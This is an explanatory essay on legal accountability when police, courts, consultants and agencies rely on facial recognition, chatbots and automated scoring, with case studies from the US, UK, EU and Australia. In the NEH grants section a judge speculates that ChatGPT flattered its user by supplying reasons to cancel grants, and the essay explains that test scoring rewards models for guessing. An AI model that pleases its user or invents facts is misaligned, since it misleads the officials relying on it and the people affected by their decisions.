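In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had been with a woman he had just met when an armed man connected with her stole his car. Officer LaShauntia Oliver found footage of the woman at a petrol station and requested a face search. The image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead and eyebrows. According to Judge Judith Levy's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved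 his choice, but the court had no evidence of how he made it. The victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up that used an eight-year-old photo of her, and Oliver applied for an arrest warrant.

Oliver knew police had the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver told her supervisor, but testified that she could not simply disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent about ten hours in jail, and the charges remained for another 19 days.

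In August 2025, Levy ruled for Oliver. A magistrate-approved warrant normally defeats a claim for false arrest, so Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly made false statements or omitted material facts in her application. There was no evidence that Oliver knew about the pregnancy or the age of the photo. She had read that Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm, but saw none on the woman in the video. Levy accepted that leaving this out of the application may have been negligent, but did not think it was reckless or that including it would have changed the outcome, since the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view.

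Woodruff also argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy found no law that required Oliver to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence. The Hand formula would easily justify the drive, but Woodruff's constitutional claim did not depend on reasonable care. Police also had another lead from a man they had caught driving the stolen car. Two days before Oliver applied for the warrant, he told them that the woman in the image was a Facebook friend called Trinidad.

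The ruling does not establish that a face match and a line-up are enough for an arrest. The ACLU had argued that the search tainted the line-up, and Levy appeared to find the group's points about the technology compelling. But Woodruff's lawyer chose not to make that argument, so Levy did not rule on it. Levy added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had identified an earlier case showing that such an arrest was unlawful. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

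### Detroit's new rules

After Woodruff sued, Detroit police leaders defended the software and blamed officers' handling of the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The police chief publicly acknowledged that presenting the person who looks most like the suspect can taint a line-up.

In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted stricter rules. Officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a face match, even with a line-up identification, unless they also have "additional independent reliable evidence". The settlement also required the department to train officers in the technology's limits and to audit earlier cases in which it had used a face search to obtain a warrant.

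These rules would have stopped Oliver's application unless she had found other evidence, such as phone records that placed Woodruff at the petrol station. But the settlement binds only Detroit, and an officer who breaks a department's rules does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

### The casino's "100% match"

In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno identified Jason Killinger, a lorry driver on a break, as a 100% match for a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence in his own name that met the stricter federal Real ID standard. He says he also tried to show the police officer, Richard Jager, a pay stub and his vehicle registration.

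Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes Jager saying on his body camera that a reasonable person would conclude from the software and the photos that one man had two IDs in different names. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. Jager's sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check Killinger's fingerprints, which cleared him.

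Jager treated the evidence against the match as evidence of fraud, so no document could change his mind. A more convincing licence only implied a better fraud. But it was far more likely that two men looked alike than that one man had corrupted a state official and then been caught returning to a casino where he once fell asleep. The fingerprint check was reliable, but it came after Killinger had spent several hours in handcuffs. The city attorney's office defends the arrest as the normal procedure for confirming an uncertain identity, according to Robison's *Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests using face ID, suit says* (2026).

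The case continued despite the fingerprints. Killinger alleges that Jager wrote a report falsely accusing him of giving the casino conflicting IDs, and that prosecutors then charged him under the name "John Doe". A police fraud investigator later concluded that he was innocent.

In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Our Town Reno reports that she also said Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Claims against him for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence continue.

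Cities do not have qualified immunity, but Section 1983 makes them liable only for violations caused by their own policies or customs. A failure to train officers can qualify if it is deliberately indifferent. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) identifies this as the central issue. Jager testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. Killinger alleges that the department had no policy on face recognition and made thousands of unlawful arrests. The US Department of Justice had published a model policy in 2017 stating that face recognition matches do not establish probable cause. The lack of training may both make Jager's mistake easier to excuse and be the main reason to hold the city responsible.

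### Arrests on a match alone, and evidence left out

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a Kentucky judge, Chad Meredith, took a firmer position in November 2026 by refusing to dismiss a lawsuit over an arrest. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, alleges that a detective in Florence arrested him for cheque fraud solely because of a face match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage.

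Meredith's ruling is in tension with Levy's comment that Oliver would probably have been immune. Levy looked for an earlier case involving face recognition, while Meredith relied on a broader rule. The facts also differ, because Oliver had a witness who picked out Woodruff, and Osorio still has to prove that the detective had no evidence except the match. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so the same appeals court could settle the immunity question for both states.

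A Florida lawsuit concerns evidence that the police allegedly already had. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), officers arrested a Fort Myers man at home, in front of his wife, and accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, hundreds of miles away. The complaint alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out:

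- the poor quality of the probe image;
- a number-plate database search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time;
- physical features that distinguished him from the suspect;
- the implausibility of someone from Fort Myers being a regular at that restaurant.

No court has tested these allegations. But if they are true, Dillon has a stronger claim than Woodruff under the test Levy applied, because the officer knew the facts he omitted. That test gives officers a reason to disclose contrary evidence but not to look for it.

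### Databases, drug dogs and number plates

Long before these cases, courts had decided when police may trust a fallible detector or database. In Arizona v. Evans (1995), a patrol car's computer showed a warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. In Herring v. United States (2009), a clerk told an investigator about a warrant that a court had recalled five months earlier. She discovered the mistake within about 15 minutes, when she looked for the paper copy, but officers had already arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun.

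The US Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence in both cases. In Evans, a court official had testified that such errors happened only once every three or four years. In Herring, the Court described the error as isolated negligence and said the result would be different if police had been reckless in maintaining their records. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had written in Evans that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. Both cases were about excluding evidence from a trial, so they do not establish that the arrests were lawful or that the person arrested could not sue.

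In Florida v. Harris (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, although the defendant may challenge those tests. The Court did not require records of the dog's performance in the field, because handlers rarely learn about the drugs a dog misses, and an apparent false alert may be a response to drugs that were there earlier.

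For a face search, an equivalent test would need to use images as poor as the ones police submit and a database as large as the one they search. Size matters because a dog usually sniffs one car that police have already stopped, while a face search compares an image with everyone in the database. If a dog falsely alerts to one car in 1,000, its alert can be good evidence about that one car, but walking the dog past 5 million cars would produce about 5,000 false alerts. Reno's attorneys said that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. A good reputation among officers is much weaker evidence than a test result.

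Green v. City and County of San Francisco (2014) is the closest of these precedents. A number-plate reader misread one digit on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and reported a wanted plate that belonged to a grey truck. A sergeant behind her could have read the plate himself but did not. Officers then handcuffed her at gunpoint. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an unconfirmed alert was not enough even for a brief stop, which requires less evidence than an arrest. It refused the sergeant immunity and left a jury to decide whether he had acted reasonably.

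Jager had immunity even though Green is binding on the federal court in Reno. The cases may be distinguishable because the sergeant in Green never looked at the plate, whereas Jager examined Killinger's licence and explained it away. A face is also harder to confirm than a plate. An officer who rereads a plate will see that a digit is wrong, but an officer who looks again at two similar faces will probably still find them similar. To confirm a face match, the officer has to check something else, such as a name, a tattoo or where the person was that day.

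## Checking generated text for invented facts

A facial recognition match gives an officer little to look up, but a chatbot's answer often names a court case, a study or a football match, and checking whether it exists usually takes minutes. Even so, police officers, lawyers, judges' staff and consultants have all put AI-invented facts into official documents.

### Why a language model invents facts

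A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text, and picks one. If someone asks when a foreign football club last played in Britain, the likely words are an opponent, a competition and a date. Those details will probably be right if the training text mentioned the match often, but the model can still produce the same kinds of details, in an equally fluent sentence, if it did not.

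Testing can encourage models to invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will therefore favour ones that guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

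Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which makes invented facts less common. But the model still composes the answer and can misread a page or fill a gap with invented details, so the links to its sources help only if somebody opens them and checks the answer against them.

### What it costs to trace a claim

An official can often find out in a minute whether a cited case exists. Reading enough of the case to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for may take ten minutes. Judging whether a summary is balanced takes far longer, because every sentence in a one-sided summary may have a genuine source, and the official has to know what the summary left out.

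Tracing a claim also depends on what records exist. UEFA, European football's governing body, lists every match in its competitions, so a match missing from the list did not happen. No such list exists for conversations between police officers, and if nobody kept notes, there may be no record to trace the claim to.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In November 2025 the English club Aston Villa was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city council's Safety Advisory Group relied heavily on West Midlands Police to assess the risk. According to Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot on 5 September to research Maccabi's last match in the UK. The results included a match against West Ham United that never took place. The results went to the silver commander, who was planning the operation and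 noted them in his plan. The intelligence manager also briefed senior officers on the results on 17 September.

The police first planned to admit Maccabi fans but changed their minds after a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, says that on 9 October the advisory group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale. The officer in overall command replied the next day with a letter containing questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

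On 16 October, after another police briefing, the group advised Aston Villa to give the away fans no tickets. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that officers had not repeated the letter's inaccuracies at that meeting. He thought the inaccuracies would still have influenced the commanders who recommended the ban.

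The decision drew heavy criticism, and the chair asked for a written report so that the group could reconsider it on 24 October. In the report, the police told the group that Maccabi had played West Ham in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. West Ham did play at home that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos in a different competition.

The group had therefore advised the ban eight days before it received the report with the false match. AI may still have played a part in the original decision, because by 16 October the false match had been in the force's planning material for almost six weeks and the chair had received the letter of 10 October.

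### The chief constable's denials

On 1 December, when MPs asked about the match, Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them "We do not use AI" and said an officer had "basically Googled" earlier matches, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports. He said he learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, and he wrote to correct his evidence three days later. Cooke published his preliminary findings in a letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January. Guildford left the force on 16 January, according to The Droitwich Standard's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

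The MPs accepted that he had not misled them intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force had disclosed its use internally by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had been warned at the first hearing that the source was in doubt. He then had five weeks to find the person who ran the search and ask to see the result, but he relied on a note from his staff instead.

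### Errors that nobody traced to AI

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. Several of the others were exaggerations of real events:

| Police claim about Amsterdam | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The response involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and that the figure of 5,000 was for a match in Paris |
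| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | A Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports recorded one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but did not specify which. AI may therefore have caused more of the errors than Cooke's letter suggests. It probably did not cause all of them, since Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption".

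The force could have corrected several of these claims, whoever or whatever produced them, by opening the Dutch reports, which it told inspectors it had assessed. The West Ham match was even easier to check. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked why nobody had telephoned London's Metropolitan Police about its experience of policing the match (Hansard (2026)).

The report would have been unbalanced even if the police had traced each claim. They did not tell the advisory group about intelligence they had that some people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against Maccabi fans. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the assessment, with officers giving too much weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed about the fans. His team gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, but could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said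 on 1 October because nobody had recorded the meeting and the British officer had thrown away his handwritten notes.

The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban would have kept out the West Ham match, but not an officer's mistaken assumption or a one-sided selection of evidence, so the force also needed someone to check claims that came from people. The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence. It also asks for guidance telling members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. With such a declaration, the silver commander would at least have known which sentence to check first.

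### Who is under investigation

The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating five people. The IOPC (2026) announced in August that three of them may have committed gross misconduct, and that each faces different allegations:

- A staff member who researched the match allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.
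- A senior officer who led the writing of the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The officer may also have misrepresented some information, which could have made the report less impartial, and mishandled sensitive intelligence.
- Guildford may have had oversight of the report and failed to ensure that it received enough scrutiny.

Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct, a less serious category. One allegedly lacked diligence in overseeing the operation, and the other's oversight of the report is in question. Both are also accused of lacking balance or impartiality towards Maccabi fans.

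These allegations divide responsibility sensibly. The researcher, who knew that the West Ham match came from Copilot, was best placed to trace it. The author had to assess the evidence as a whole. A chief constable cannot read every source, but he can ask who has checked them, particularly when a report will be used to justify an almost unprecedented ban.

The IOPC says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, which is hard to reconcile with the decision having been made on 16 October. The IOPC may mean that the report supported keeping the ban when the group reconsidered it. If so, the failures could be less serious, since an error in a report that only supported an existing decision may have done less harm.

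Nobody has yet been found to have done anything wrong. The IOPC will decide whether anyone has a case to answer when its investigation ends, and Police Professional reported in September that the investigation was ongoing. Guildford's retirement does not prevent a hearing, although the force can no longer dismiss him.

### The stricter rule for lawyers

English lawyers already have a clear duty to trace their sources. In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (2025), a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, but the man's solicitors dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The High Court considered the case together with a claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited in that claim did not exist.

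The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court compared it to a lawyer's responsibility for checking a trainee's work. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but decided against them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. She had denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or deliberately cited fake cases.

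Under this rule, the silver commander could not have excused himself by saying that the intelligence manager ran the search. The court did not ask whether checking was worth the effort, as a judge applying the Hand formula would. It hardly needed to, because looking up a case takes almost no effort and a false one can mislead a court.

The rule does not fit other officials perfectly. Lawyers owe special duties to the court, and they have databases containing nearly every case they might cite. They also usually face an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, such as Haringey's lawyers. The advisory group in Birmingham had no opponent to test what the police told it, so an error was less likely to come out later. That is a reason to expect more checking from the police.

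### Judges who withdrew their orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Neals's opinion, in a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders, contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier decisions. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in education, named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

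The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion and that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the Mississippi order. They said each court had released a draft before the usual review. According to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, upbraided both judges. Litigants could not have sued the judges for damages, because American judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts, so the practical remedy was to replace the rulings.

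Both chambers had a review process, and Neals's chambers also prohibited generative AI. Neither measure prevented the errors, because both chambers issued the drafts without that review. Wingate has since required that a second clerk review each draft and that staff attach a printed copy of every case cited. Attaching printouts is a simple and useful control, since nobody can print a case that does not exist, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the cases.

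### What a client should check in a consultant's report

In 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. It examined the system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court case about Robodebt. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

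Deloitte's original report listed 141 references, and the corrected version listed 127. If the 14 missing references were all invented, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, checking 20 references would have taken less than two hours. Finding one invented reference should have led the department to check the rest or send the report back for Deloitte to check them.

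The department should have checked the quotation, however few other sources it sampled. The quotation concerned the legality of government decisions, and the department could have compared it with the court's published documents. It is reasonable to expect a client to check any source that supports an important conclusion, and to sample the others.

The department said the corrections did not affect the review's substance or recommendations. That may be true if the recommendations rested on Deloitte's examination of the system itself. But if the firm could remove a tenth of its references without changing a conclusion, the department should have asked what evidence each conclusion depended on. Checking whether the review was fair would be harder, because it takes someone who knows the system well. Agencies often hire consultants because they lack such people or want an outside view. An agency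 can still ask the consultant to disclose any use of AI and to keep a file linking each finding to its evidence.

### Certifying AI-drafted police reports

Some American police officers now use software that drafts reports from their body-camera audio. Tracing a statement to its source is slower when the source is a recording. An officer who watches an hour of footage to check a draft may lose all the time the software saved. She can check it against her memory instead, but if she reads the draft first, it may influence what she remembers, and her memory is then no longer independent evidence.

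Some mistakes are obvious. In Heber City, Utah, software produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Other mistakes are easy to miss. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police they would not accept AI-drafted narratives, and cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

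California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, allows police to draft reports with AI if they meet certain conditions. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that he or she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and what footage it processed. A Utah law passed in 2025 also requires a disclosure and a certification of accuracy.

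### Whether a signature produces checking

A signature makes it harder for an officer to deny responsibility, because she must know whether she did the review she certified and cannot easily claim that she thought it was somebody else's job. California also makes it a crime for officers to knowingly include false statements in a crime report, but an officer who carelessly signs a false sentence may believe it, in which case she has not knowingly included a false statement.

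There is much less reason to think that signing makes people check. Officers already signed their reports before AI began drafting them, and the two federal judges issued their rulings under their own names. A well-known 2012 study claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers later failed to replicate this with a larger sample, and the journal retracted the study in 2021 after others found evidence of fabricated data. Even the original claim was about honesty rather than noticing errors, and an officer can sincerely certify a report that she has read too quickly.

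The draft that California requires agencies to keep may be more useful than the signature, because a supervisor can compare it with the final report. One unchanged draft proves little, since it may have been correct. A long run of them is more revealing. Suppose an audit against footage finds that 5% of drafts contain an important error (an invented figure), and an officer has signed 60 drafts without changing a word. If her drafts are typical, the chance that none of the 60 contained such an error is:

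0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 5%

She has probably signed at least one false report, and her supervisor has good reason to compare several of them with the recordings.

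## When a signature is not a real decision

A court can cancel a decision without finding that any official was careless or dishonest. In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and an official's signature is not enough to show that it did. The person who made the decision must have had legal authority to make it and must have considered everything the law requires. The reasons given must be the real ones, and the law must permit them.

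Signing in someone else's name can be legitimate. In Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), the owners of an English food factory objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had requisitioned it. The Court of Appeal held that officials can normally exercise a minister's powers, because ministers cannot take every decision themselves. It is unsettled whether software can also exercise those powers.

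The decision-maker also does not have to read every page. In Morgan v. United States (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had capped their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed staff to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said the traders' lawyers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. Claimants therefore have a right to a decision-maker who actually considers the evidence, but they can rarely find out whether this happened.

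### How ChatGPT classified humanities grants

One group of claimants did find out. In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives, after President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how officials chose which grants to end.

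NEH staff rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then reviewed the list. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

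Neither Fox nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left to recover.

ChatGPT answered "yes" for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibit, for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered "yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a programme for veterans in West Texas.

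McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is speculation, and ChatGPT did not always find a reason, as its answer about West Texas shows. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to a term as broad as DEI if nobody defines it.

### Who decided to end the grants

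Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens. Michael McDonald was the acting chair in April 2025. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations on the list, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the explanation showed no connection to DEI, and added that "it's your decision".

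Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the NEH's official channels, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature on them. McDonald later testified that he had been the "final decider", but he could not explain why some grants survived and similar ones did not, and McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf".

One version of the notice also told recipients that their grants failed to comply with the grant terms. DOGE had not checked whether anyone had complied, so noncompliance cannot have been the real reason.

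The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ruled this record incomplete, and the government eventually produced about 3,700 more documents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also rejected the government's objections to having NEH officials and DOGE staff testify. The new evidence changed her conclusion about who had made the decision. In July 2025 she had thought the claimants were unlikely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers, but in May 2026 she ruled that it had.

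### What the judge ruled, and what she left open

McMahon cancelled the terminations on three grounds:

- DOGE had no statutory authority to choose or terminate NEH grants.
- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because they penalised grants for views associated with DEI and for their connection with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select grants.

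Some press accounts say that McMahon found the terminations "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for badly reasoned agency decisions. The claimants argued this, but she did not decide the point. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and winning it would not have given the claimants anything more. Collins (2026) reports the grounds correctly in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

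The distinction limits what the case establishes about verification. A finding that the terminations were arbitrary might have meant that officials must check ChatGPT's answers before acting on them. In her free speech ruling, however, McMahon wrote that it made no difference whether the DEI label was accurate, because DOGE had ended grants for a reason the Constitution forbids. The terminations would still have been unlawful if an expert had read every application and classified each one correctly.

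The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He had also done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief.

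This part of the ruling has the widest application. Once officials adopt a system's classifications, the government is responsible for them under the Constitution. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit took a similar view of Michigan's fraud software. Checking a few answers might have shown Fox how poor the classifications were, but the government would still have been responsible for them.

The claimants had sued the officials only in their official capacities, so no official risked paying personally. McMahon awarded no damages. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reports that the NEH was offering to reinstate the grants by the end of June.

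The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the claimants, told grant holders that the government still had to obey the ruling during the appeal.

### When a score counts as the decision

The test in European data protection law is whether a human took part in the decision at all, rather than whether the official who signed it had authority. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most useful to public bodies,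 since a government can pass a law that lets its tax or benefits office automate decisions.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the company gave only a general outline, saying the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision.

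The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to meet the requirements of Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

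The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a supplier and stops payments whenever the score is high. A caseworker's signature on each letter would not necessarily take the scores outside Article 22. (Police work mostly falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.)

The court did not say how strongly someone must rely on a score. The share of cases in which staff follow the score can mislead as a measure of reliance. A caseworker who agrees with 97 of 100 scores may have investigated all 100 cases and found three errors, or she may have rejected three scores at random without looking at any case. Her reliance is better judged by what she read besides the score, how long she had and whether she could have decided differently without her manager's permission.

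If a public body breaches Article 22, the person affected can seek compensation for financial loss or distress. Regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each EU country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

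European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 had already set out a workable test. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Neither McDonald nor the DOGE employees would pass it. McDonald had the legal authority but could not save any grant on the list. Fox and Cavanaugh could save any grant, but they had no legal authority or experience of judging humanities projects, and they had only a short description of each one.

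British public bodies now have less reason to present an automated decision as a human one. The law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. It now generally permits them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records and ethnicity.

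This is more honest than requiring a signature from someone who has no time to think. However, it delays the human check until after the decision, and only people who object will get one. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations that break the rules, and people can claim compensation.

### The Australian letter that was not a decision

In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), the lack of human thought helped the government. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter saying the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying it had never decided to waive that interest.

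Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not considered whether to waive the interest and had not seen the letter before it went out, so although the letter looked like a decision, there was no decision for Pintarich to enforce.

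Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work, and that letting an agency disown a letter like this one would undermine good administration. His concern is serious because members of the public see only the letter and cannot know whether anyone thought about it. The majority's rule lets an agency avoid being bound by its own mistakes, and may make some automated acts harder to challenge under statutes that let courts review only "decisions".

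The majority had a reason for its approach. If every computer-generated letter bound the tax office, a typing error could waive a large debt that Parliament wanted it to collect. But the office, unlike Pintarich, could reduce that risk by having someone read letters about large debts before sending them.

Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating. Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the department head's own. An agency with such a provision cannot easily claim that nobody decided. The provision does not make a decision correct, and it would not have made Robodebt's income averaging lawful.

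### What current rules require before a decision

Governments have also written rules about human oversight that apply before anyone goes to court. They differ in who must check, what that person must look at and what happens if nobody does:

| Rule | Who must check | What they must check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained staff with the authority to intervene, appointed by the body using the system | How a high-risk system is working and whether to follow its output | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
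| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies and the trained staff who operate their systems | "High-impact" systems, through testing, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring | The agency must stop using a non-compliant system unless it grants a waiver |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human decision-maker, for the two highest of four impact levels | The final decision, after the department has assessed and tested the system | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration |
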